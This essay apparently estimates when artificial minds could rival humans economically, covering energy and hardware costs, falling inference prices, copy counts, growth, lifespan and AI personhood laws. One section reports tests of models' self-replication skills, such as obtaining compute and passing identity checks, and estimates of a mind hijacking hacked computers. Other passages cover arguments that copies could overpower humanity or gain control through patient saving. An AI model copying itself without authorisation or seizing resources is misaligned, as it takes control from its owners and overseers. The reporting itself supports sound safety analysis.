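The figure in the last row is a thousand times the figure in the first. It would be unfair to attribute all of that energy to a person's job, since people don't live in order to work. An employer cares only about the wage, not about any of these figures. But to compare how much energy humans and machines would each take from a common supply, we need the last row, and we should also count the energy used to manufacture and cool the machine.

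Electricity is usually the smaller part of the cost of running an artificial mind. If chips, buildings and cooling equipment cost $35,000 per kilowatt of power and last four years, or about 35,000 hours, they cost $1 per kilowatt for every hour of use, ten times as much as electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. A person may also have to check the output. If checking an hour's worth takes ten minutes of a $60-an-hour supervisor's time, that adds $10.

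Training is expensive, but all copies of a model share the cost. If training costs $1 billion and a million copies run continuously for two years, each copy's share is about 6 cents an hour. With only a thousand copies, it is $57 an hour, and a skilled human would probably be cheaper. Every human worker, by contrast, needs a separate upbringing. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports an estimate that the cost of training the leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion model would cost $43 billion to train three years later, and would need 43 times as many hours of use to keep the training cost per hour the same.

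Comparing costs per hour can also mislead, because machines and people work at different speeds. If a machine that costs $60 an hour does in ten minutes what takes a $30-an-hour employee four hours, the machine's work costs $10 and the employee's costs $120.

Failures can reverse this result. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. It needs two attempts on average, so a completed task costs $2, against $30 for a human who succeeds every time. If the chance of a mistake is the same in every hour, the machine needs an average of 2^10, or 1,024, attempts to complete a ten-hour task. At $10 an attempt, the completed task costs $10,240, against $300 for the human, even if checking the attempts costs nothing. For long tasks, reliability can matter much more than the price of computing. A tenfold price cut would still leave the machine's cost at $1,024, but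 if the machine could work for four hours before its chance of success fell to half, the task would take about 5.7 attempts and cost $57.

### The break-even

At $0.10 per kWh, a $30 hourly wage buys 300 kWh. A machine that does the job at human speed could therefore draw 300 kW before its electricity cost as much as the employee. That is as much power as 15,000 brains use. With the other costs included, the break-even power P is:

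P = (w − m) / (p + k)

Here w is the hourly wage, m is the hourly cost of supervision, p is the price of electricity per kWh and k is the hourly cost of equipment per kilowatt. If equipment costs $1 per kilowatt each hour and supervision costs nothing, P falls from 300 kW to about 27 kW. Adding $10 an hour for supervision lowers it to 18 kW, which is the power used by about 900 human brains. A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 kW, so an employer could use a whole server for one worker's job and still save money, provided the server could do the job.

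This changes Krauss's date even if we accept all his figures. His date is when computers would match the brain's power consumption, but a computer can replace a worker long before that. Getting from 10 TW to 300 kW takes 25 doublings of efficiency instead of 40. At his rate of one every three years, that would take until 2090, or until about 2100 to reach the 27 kW target, which allows for equipment. The doublings may never happen, but if they do, both dates fall within the century that his argument treated as safe.

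The 300 kW break-even holds only while there are few machines. A billion machines at 300 kW each would draw 300 TW, about 15 times the world's total energy use and 90 times its electricity use. At $0.10 per kWh, their electricity would cost $263 trillion a year, more than twice the output of the world economy. The price of electricity would rise long before there were a billion machines, and those that broke even at $0.10 would become unaffordable.

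The next table shows how the machine's efficiency affects the competition if artificial minds get a tenth of the world's present electricity. It includes only electricity costs.

| Power of one machine | Machines a tenth of world electricity could run | People whose total energy use it equals | Highest electricity price at which it beats a $30 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kW | 1.1 million | 125 | $0.10 per kWh |
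| 30 kW | 11 million | 12.5 | $1 per kWh |
| 3 kW | 110 million | 1.25 | $10 per kWh |
| 20 W | 16 billion | 0.008 | $1,500 per kWh |

The more energy each machine uses, the more it competes with humans, but the fewer machines a tenth of the world's electricity can run. The total is the same either way, so we can't tell from one machine's efficiency how much electricity machines as a whole will leave for us.

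The last column is more worrying for humans. An inefficient machine becomes too expensive to run when electricity prices rise, but the owner of a 3 kW machine could pay $10 per kWh, a hundred times the price in the example, and still save money by not employing a human. Few households could pay that much for long. The most the owner could pay would fall if competition between machines pushed pay for the work below $30 an hour.

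### How fast prices are falling

AI companies sell text by the token, a fragment of a word. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But an answer can still become more expensive if a new model uses more tokens to produce it. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper and the model uses a hundred times as many, the answer costs ten times more.

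For this reason, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run whole benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had required more costly models. The best available performance can therefore get more expensive. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is that training lets models solve harder tasks partly by letting them work through many more steps, which these tasks often need.

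In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate a faster decline. They found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

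*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index for text and code from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for each model's ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year, with an error range of 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

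A 13-fold decline in a year is a drop of 92 percent. The two results differ because they describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye track prices for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Employers replacing workers would have strong reasons to look for the cheapest model, but switching isn't free, and a model that does well in an exam may do badly in an office.

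The price of a completed task would be the most useful figure, but it is also the least certain. The first version of Zhu's paper included a result on it, which he later withdrew. Two of his three later series rise and one falls, but the margins of error are too wide to establish a change in any of them. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His results don't refute Roodman and Bye's estimate, because his data include only 14 of the 87 models they used.

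To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose a human-equivalent cost $3,000 an hour today and had to reach $30.

| Annual fall in price | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 1.8 |
| 5-fold to 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2 to 2.9 |
| 40 percent (Zhu's central estimate) | 9 |
| 10 percent (the slow end of Zhu's range) | 42 |

None of these rates gives a time close to a century. But each would have to continue for the full time shown in the table, and Zhu warns that his rate does not support a forecast. The calculation also fails if the price per completed task isn't falling. Companies may also be selling below cost to win customers, or training their models to do well on popular benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times, the cost of producing intelligence need not fall as fast as the price of a benchmark score.

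These studies compare machines with older machines, but the science exam also allows a rough comparison with people. A specialist who earned $30 an hour and took 15 minutes per question would cost $7.50 per answer. By that estimate, the machine was 25 times cheaper in January 2025 and almost 19,000 times cheaper 18 months later. For work of this kind, cost is already no reason to think that competition is far off. But jobs involve more than answering multiple-choice questions, including long tasks, in which mistakes accumulate, and work that someone has to check.

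### Why cheaper minds could use more energy

More efficient machines may not leave more energy for everyone else, because efficiency can increase total energy use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that this had happened with coal. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, so steam power became cheaper, people used it for many more purposes, and Britain burned more coal than before. Economists call this the Jevons effect.

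Whether it occurs depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let e be the energy that one task takes, and suppose that the price of the task is proportional to e. If the number of tasks people buy is proportional to e^(−ε), total energy use is proportional to e^(1−ε). The exponent ε is the price elasticity of demand. Suppose machines become ten times more efficient:

- If ε is 0.5, people buy 3.2 times as many tasks, and energy use falls by 68 percent.
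- If ε is 1, they buy ten times as many, and energy use stays the same.
- If ε is 1.5, they buy 32 times as many, and energy use more than triples.

Refrigerators belong in the first group, since few people would buy a second one just because it is efficient. General computing in the early 2010s was close to the middle case. According to the blog that published *Energetics of the brain and AI*, computing capacity and energy efficiency had grown at almost the same pace, so energy use had barely changed, and it was hard to predict which would grow faster.

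AI has recently been above the middle case. The IEA figures in the previous section show a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50 percent rise in total energy. Together they imply that AI-focused data centres did about 15 times as much work in 2025, measured in tasks of a constant kind, which would make ε about 1.2. That probably overstates how demand responds to price alone, because AI also became more capable in 2025 and people would have used more of it even at the old price.

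The effect could be especially strong near the break-even point. A human-equivalent mind that needs 400 kW costs $40 an hour in electricity, so no employer runs it in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and it adds nothing to electricity demand. If engineers halve its consumption, it costs $20 an hour, employers start using it, and each mind they run adds 200 kW to demand. Replacing the worker offsets little of that increase, because the worker still has to eat and heat a home.

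## Estimating how fast artificial minds could multiply

Even cheap artificial minds would hardly compete with humans if the world could run only a few thousand of them. Whether they stay that rare depends on copying the software and on supplying computers to run it, which costs far more. A trained AI system is a file, and a fast data-centre connection can copy a file of a trillion bytes in about a quarter of an hour. People who imagine billions of minds appearing overnight are usually thinking only of this step. But each copy also needs a computer to run on, and someone has to build that computer, power it and eventually replace it.

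### The copies formula

The number of artificial minds that can run at once is

N = C / c

where C is the total compute available to them and c is the compute that one mind needs, both in operations per second. Making more files changes neither. N doubles if factories double the hardware or if better software halves what each mind needs.

We can estimate C fairly well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the stock has grown since. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 15 million can perform about 3 × 10^22.

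We know much less about c. Estimates in the previous section ran from 10^13 to 4 × 10^20. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses 10^15 in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. He takes this figure from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds that 15 million H100s could run | Years to reach 8 billion if the number triples every year |
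|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 billion | 0.9 |
| 10^14 | 300 million | 3 |
| 10^15 | 30 million | 5 |
| 10^16 | 3 million | 7 |
| 10^18 | 30,000 | 11 |
| 4 × 10^20 | 75 | 17 |

The middle column estimates how many minds the chips could run, assuming that suitable software exists and that the chips run at full speed and do nothing else. Real chips fall well short of their top speed and spend much of their time training new models. On the other hand, a machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an employee works about 2,000, so 30 million minds could work as many hours as about 130 million employees.

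The first and last rows differ by a factor of 40 million in the compute one mind needs, but by only 16 years in the date. If growth is fast, our uncertainty about how much compute a mind needs has little effect on the date, and the growth rate matters far more.

### Why copying might be the decisive advantage

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would need no childhood or law school and could start work at once. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, perhaps after repaying a loan for its own brain and body. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that minimum, another copy pays for itself, so copying continues until their pay falls to the minimum.

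Most uploads might refuse to take part in this, but a few willing ones could fill the whole profession of contract law, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who accept the lowest pay. They would multiply fastest, and lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. Wages would fall towards subsistence even as total wealth rose.

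The argument needs fewer assumptions for an AI system that isn't an upload. Its owner decides how many copies to run, and only has to compare what another copy would earn with what it would cost. The argument's weak point is that copying continues until pay barely covers running costs only if several owners compete, or if an owner can't stop others from pirating its model. Hanson himself suggests that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep prices up, and a company with the only good model would have the same reason to hold back.

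Hanson also names several obstacles that would slow the process. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Early uploads without good bodies would displace programmers sooner than janitors. Governments might ban copying, although he thinks a ban would only delay the process unless nearly all countries joined in. He argues that owners would want more minds, but even without these obstacles he expects the upload population to grow only "as fast as factories could generate new upload brains and bodies".

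In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) compares making another digital mind with raising a child. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might not be able to do productive work for close to three decades. A digital mind costs only the hardware that runs it. At the prices in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which include the building and cooling, hardware for a mind that needs 10^15 operations a second costs about $14,000.

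At $30 an hour, such a mind would earn back the price of its hardware in 20 days of continuous work. If each mind spent all its earnings on more hardware, and neither pay nor prices changed, the population would double about every three weeks. No industry could supply chips that fast. Chip prices would rise and pay would fall long before supply reached that limit, but the example shows that a shortage of money is unlikely to hold the numbers down.

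Human populations grow slowly by comparison. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survived and a generation lasted 28 years, their numbers would grow by about 5.5 percent a year.

### Several hundred million copies at the start

Holden Karnofsky estimates how many minds there might be at the beginning in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI system takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just trained one owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running it takes 10^14 a second:

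10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The compute used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much compute such a system might need, and Karnofsky adjusts them to fit an arrival around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run the system is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training compute is about ten times what Cotra expects to be available in 2036, and close to the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of the training requirement. He says the central estimates would give more copies but a later date. He also treats the first human-level AI as a single system trained in one enormous run, which he calls a simplification.

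The result depends entirely on the ratio of the two inputs. If running a copy took 10^16 operations a second, there would be 3 million copies. If instead training took only 10^27 operations, there would be about 300,000. But a smaller training run would not necessarily limit the number of copies, because the developer could rent other people's chips. The upper limit therefore depends on the whole world's compute, not just the developer's. A training run of 10^30 operations would take all the AI chips counted above about a year at full speed.

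Karnofsky then argues that a population of this size could overpower humanity if it tried. His estimate of the population's size doesn't depend on that argument, so rejecting the idea of a robot uprising is no reason to reject the estimate.

### Growth over a century

If the number of minds starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to reach 8 billion, roughly the number of humans, is

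t = ln(8 × 10^9 / N₀) / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Years from one million minds | Years from one thousand minds |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 8 | 14 |
| 100% (doubling) | 13 | 23 |
| 30% | 34 | 61 |
| 17% | 57 | 100 |
| 9.4% | 100 | 177 |
| 3% | 304 | 538 |

A population of one million artificial minds would have to grow by less than 9.4 percent a year to stay below 8 billion for a century. For a population of one thousand, the limit is about 17 percent. Growth of 9.4 percent a year means doubling every 7.7 years, which would be extraordinary for a human population but unremarkable for a young industry. If compute grew only as fast as the world economy, at about 3 percent a year, and software didn't improve, the number of artificial minds would stay small for centuries.

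The growth period starts when artificial minds arrive. If the first million appear in 2086, their number would need to grow by 25 percent a year to reach 8 billion 40 years later, in 2126. Starting from a thousand, it would need to grow by 49 percent a year.

In the earlier competition model, the number of machines that would crowd humans out depends on how much each one takes from us, so 8 billion is not a special threshold. The test is also easy to misuse as a forecast. Tripling every year for eight years is possible, but tripling for thirty years gives an absurd number. The test is more useful for asking what would keep growth below 9.4 percent a year for most of a century.

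### How fast compute is growing

Compute is now growing much too fast for the claim to be safe. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release.

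That rate describes new chips, but the formula uses the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the number of minds grew only 2.5-fold a year, one million would become 8 billion in about 10 years, and one thousand would take about 17.

Software adds to this. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much agent work. In the formula, C rose and c fell. But developers can use the extra capacity to run larger models that think for longer, which raises c again and produces better minds instead of more of them.

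AI could speed up its own software improvements. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that the effect depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of AI researchers lets the same chips run twice as many, and the population keeps doubling until something else stops it. If each doubling of effort produces only half a doubling in quality, the increases shrink. One initial doubling then leads to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 doublings in total, so the population quadruples and stops growing. 80,000 Hours considers it quite likely, though not certain, that the returns are high enough for the loop to continue.

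Suppose, to be cautious, that chip sales never grow again. The stock of chips tripled in a year to 15 million H100-equivalents, so about 10 million of them were new. If chips last four years and sales stay at 10 million a year, the stock levels off at 40 million, enough for 80 million minds at 10^15 operations a second each. Running 8 billion minds would then require better software to cut the compute per mind a hundredfold, which over a century is a reduction of only 4.5 percent a year.

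The compute per mind might start at 10^18 instead of 10^15. Then 40 million chips would run only 80,000 minds, and c would have to fall by about 11 percent a year. That is possible too, but nobody can be sure that software will keep improving that fast for a hundred years.

### Power, chips and minerals

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* describes servers that use about 0.4 kilowatts for every 10^15 operations a second. If eight billion minds each needed 10^15 operations a second, they would draw 3.2 terawatts, about as much electricity as the world uses today. The hardware for each mind would cost $14,000 and need replacing every four years, so the total would be $28 trillion a year, roughly what the world now invests in everything from houses to railways.

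At today's prices and efficiency, we could not come close to affording as many artificial minds as there are people, though physics would allow it. A tenfold improvement in both would reduce the requirement to a tenth of the world's electricity and $2.8 trillion a year. If each mind needed 10^16 operations a second instead, running 8 billion of them on today's technology would take ten times the world's electricity, and the hardware would cost more than twice the output of the world economy. Reaching 8 billion would then require an enormous expansion of industry or a very large gain in efficiency.

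Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly than chip sales. If it kept growing by 15 percent a year, as the IEA projects until 2030, and each mind's energy use stayed the same, one million minds would take 64 years to become 8 billion, and one thousand would take 114. This is the best physical argument for slow growth, but it leaves out gains in efficiency. Developers are also finding power for very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, the record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months.

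Chips may run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that if current trends continue, demand will soon outgrow supply, particularly for AI agents, and the best models will become more expensive to use. Such a shortage would slow growth for a while, but it would also make new chip factories more profitable, so it is weak evidence that growth will stay slow for a century.

The section on shared needs described the argument that machines depend on increasingly scarce materials. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment after industry had doubled several times. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, so he finds it would barely slow growth. A commenter on his analysis made a quick estimate that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate of production would cost more than the entire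 economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both, but gold is hard to avoid in electronics.

### Dependence on human workers

Humans still build the chip factories, power lines and mines that artificial minds depend on, so these minds can multiply only as fast as people expand those industries, and people can stop expanding them. Robots that could do this work would weaken the limit, so the number of robots matters even for minds that run only in data centres.

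There are very few useful robots today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Robotic arms, a more mature industry, show that making a useful product isn't enough for an industry to grow as fast as software. Manufacturers made about 570,000 arms, and production was doubling only every eight years, slightly longer than the 7.7 years in the century test.

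Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They found that demand in past emergencies had typically multiplied the pace of growth by 1.4 to 2.2. During the Second World War, for example, the United States went from increasing its fighter plane production by 25 percent a year to nearly tripling it. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

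A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

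Even at a constant 10 million robots a year, it would take 800 years to make 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. If production doubled every year, it would take about ten years. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out such growth because they assume that humans run the factories, and they expect robots that build robots to become important only after the first large wave.

### When machines build machines

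*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) continues from the end of that analysis. Binder assumes that AI can do all the mental work humans do, and can therefore control robots, but that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses the United States government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining needed to make it.

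He uses these tables and the equipment each industry owns to calculate that the whole system would take about a year to produce a second copy of itself, including the robots and chips that replace its workers. An economy can't do this today because it would have no one to staff the new factories.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, with all output reinvested | About a year |
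| Half the output goes to people | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Close to two years |
| Robots and compute cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | Just over two years |
| Better choice of production methods | Four to eight months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. Other estimates that assume full automation give similar results, including 2025 work by Davidson and Hadshar, which Binder cites. Trammell and Korinek also conclude from economic theory that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even if the machines did no research.

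Growth would start slowly because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity production would double in about four years and again in another two. Going from one million minds to 8 billion takes 13 doublings. If the hardware took five years to double the first time and two years for each later doubling, reaching 8 billion would take 29 years.

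Most of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right about this, but says they are then making a claim about technology, not economics. If humans still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. That seems right if workers can move easily, but less so if the task takes ten years to learn or people prefer not to do it.

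Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* also doubted that chip factories could double every year, because the factories are extremely complex and their equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the total and that the industry could start building more capacity earlier. But he admitted that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. An average over hundreds of industries wouldn't reveal that only one supplier knows how to build a particular machine. This objection seems stronger for the first few doublings than for a century, which leaves plenty of time to train a second supplier.

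Another commenter asked who would want so many products, since nobody buys a car every other day. Someone replied that countries could put the output into an arms race, which has no natural limit. Unlike cars, artificial minds can work, so an owner may want another one even if no consumer does.

Binder thinks that government regulation would slow the growth but that stopping it everywhere would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the rest. Someone who expects a century without rivalry could still hope for a treaty, since few countries can make advanced chips, but the treaty would have to hold for as long as the machines could multiply.

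### Copying without permission

If a system could copy itself onto other computers, its owners might lose control of how many copies exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 simplified tasks, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

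The UK AI Security Institute thought that these models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, and it had found no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. The models were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute also warned that a model able to do every task separately might still fail at the whole sequence. If a real attempt took four steps and each had a 60 percent chance of success, only 13 percent of attempts would succeed, even if nobody noticed them. More recent models are probably better at these tasks, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

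A mind that copied itself without authorisation would be taking over existing hardware, not adding to the supply. Sotala estimated the effect of a mind hacking about 350,000 personal computers, as many as in the largest networks of infected machines known in 2012. Even if each computer were a hundred times as powerful as those of the time, and a mind needed only 10^13 operations a second, the stolen machines could run only 12,000 copies. To multiply much further, the copies would have to break into data centres or earn money to rent space in them, and nobody else could use the chips they were running on.

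## Working out what an unlimited lifespan adds

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and the file does not age. If the owner keeps the file, a copy made in 2076 will be identical to today's. Chips and disks fail, but the owner can move the file to new ones, so an artificial mind could outlast every machine it runs on. It would also be able to work for its whole existence, with no childhood or retirement.

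Keeping a mind running forever need not cost much. In the previous section's example, the hardware for a mind that needs 10^15 operations a second cost $14,000 and lasted four years. A century would take 25 sets, or $350,000 at today's prices. That is $3,500 a year, plus about $350 for electricity, which together is less than most pensions. A mind that needed 10^18 operations a second would cost almost $4 million a year, so it would keep running only if someone valued it enough to pay that.

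A stored model retains only what it had learned when its developer saved it. Most current models don't change their weights as they work, so ten years of office work would not by itself make one more experienced. Its owner can train it further or give it notes on past work, but a mind that keeps learning on the job gains the most from an unlimited lifespan.

### How long models last today

AI models have had very short working lives. People who call AI immortal are usually thinking of the file that stores a model rather than the time it spends in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which the company withdrew its Claude models from its own platforms.

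| Model | Date of version | Retired | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

If chips last four years, all of these models were in service for less time than the chips they ran on. The models still worked, but Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

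A model can therefore be replaced even while it is profitable. Suppose an old model earns $2 an hour on a server that costs $1 an hour to run, and a new model would earn $10 on the same server. The old one makes a profit, but its owner gives up $8 for every hour it stays. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and his colleague, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expect digital minds to face the same pressure, and describe minds that could live for a very long time but actually live very briefly.

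Developers have begun to keep the files of retired models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. The promise holds for at least as long as the company exists, though a company may fail long before a century is up. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3 after its retirement, but the company has not promised the same for other models.

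The short service lives of individual models are poor evidence against rivalry, though, because the population of models persists, and so does the wealth their owners earn from them. Obsolescence mainly weakens the argument that a *particular* mind would accumulate skill or money for centuries. To do that, it would need an owner with a reason to keep it, or hardware of its own.

### Could a patient saver end up owning everything?

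Korinek points out that a machine could gain control of resources through patience. This would be a slower kind of takeover. Humans spend their savings in old age, and their heirs divide and spend the rest. A mind that never retired and needed little could reinvest nearly all its income, and compound interest would eventually make it richer than everyone else combined.

Whether this matters within a century depends on the numbers. Let s be the saver's starting share of all wealth, r the yearly growth of its wealth and g the yearly growth of everyone else's. The time until it owns half of everything is

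t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + r) / (1 + g))

Suppose the saver starts with 1 percent of all wealth and grows it at 5 percent a year, while everyone else's wealth grows at 2 percent. The saver then holds half of all wealth after t = ln(99) / ln(1.05 / 1.02), or about 158 years. After 100 years the saver holds about 15 percent.

| Growth of the saver's wealth per year | Share after 100 years | Years until it owns half |
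|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.6% | 471 |
| 5% | 15% | 158 |
| 7% | 55% | 96 |
| 10% | 95% | 61 |
| 30% | Almost everything | 19 |

To own half within a century, the saver would have to grow at about 6.8 percent a year without a break.

We can separate the effect of long life from the effect of good investments by considering a human family that starts with the same 1 percent and earns the same 5 percent, but whose heirs spend or give away half the fortune every 30 years. After a century the family has about 2 percent, compared with 15 percent for the artificial mind that doesn't die. The difference is a lot of money, but the other 85 percent still belongs to everyone else, whose wealth has grown sevenfold. They are worse off only when bidding for things like land, whose supply hasn't grown with their wealth.

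It is also generous to assume that a mind starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth, because households own roughly $500 trillion and 1 percent of that is $5 trillion. A mind that started with $1 million would need almost 700 years to own half of the world's wealth at 5 percent growth, and about 265 years at 10 percent. But five million such minds would together start with 1 percent, so their combined wealth matters more than how long any one of them lives.

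Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tried something similar. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent out at interest for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. The cities had taken some money out, as Franklin intended, but the American economy had grown so much faster than the funds that they were a smaller part of it than when they began. Two funds don't prove much, but institutions have been able to save for centuries, and none of them owns half the world's wealth.

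One reason is that a high return is hard to sustain. As a saver's fortune grows, the saver runs out of unusually good investments. Governments can also tax the saver. In the main example, a 60 percent tax on its returns, or a tax of about 2.9 percent a year on its wealth, would keep its share at 1 percent indefinitely.

Wars and revolutions destroy fortunes too. If the saver has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, it has a 37 percent chance of keeping its fortune for 100 years and a 20 percent chance of keeping it for 158. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that if upheavals came at their historical intervals, but on the timescale of digital minds, a normal human lifetime would contain implausibly many of them. Their concern is for humans, but a patient saver would have the same problem.

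Long life alone is therefore a weak source of rivalry within a century. People who rely on it tend to extend the compound-interest curve until it reaches 100 percent, without asking who would pay the interest. The argument becomes much stronger if minds can spend their earnings on copies of themselves. A copy that earns back the price of its hardware within months returns far more than 10 percent a year, at least until competition lowers its pay. Most of the danger then comes from copying, and long life helps the winners keep their gains.

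### Who can own property for a century?

The saver described so far is hypothetical, because an artificial mind cannot now own property in its own name. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, which have their own rights and duties. Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

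Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. Its definition of legal personhood includes the rights of persons other than individuals, so a court could not treat an AI system as a kind of company either. Tennessee's law took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it excludes software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in state law.

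Other bills are more explicit about property. LegiList's *SB 1474* (2026) describes a Missouri proposal that would have barred AI systems from owning title to property and attributed any assets associated with them to humans or organisations. In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett said his bill would prevent AI systems from being "property holders", according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). Claggett chairs the committee that has to consider the bill, and in November 2026 he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, as News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reports.

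Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states not* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. According to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026), a Kentucky legislator announced another in September.

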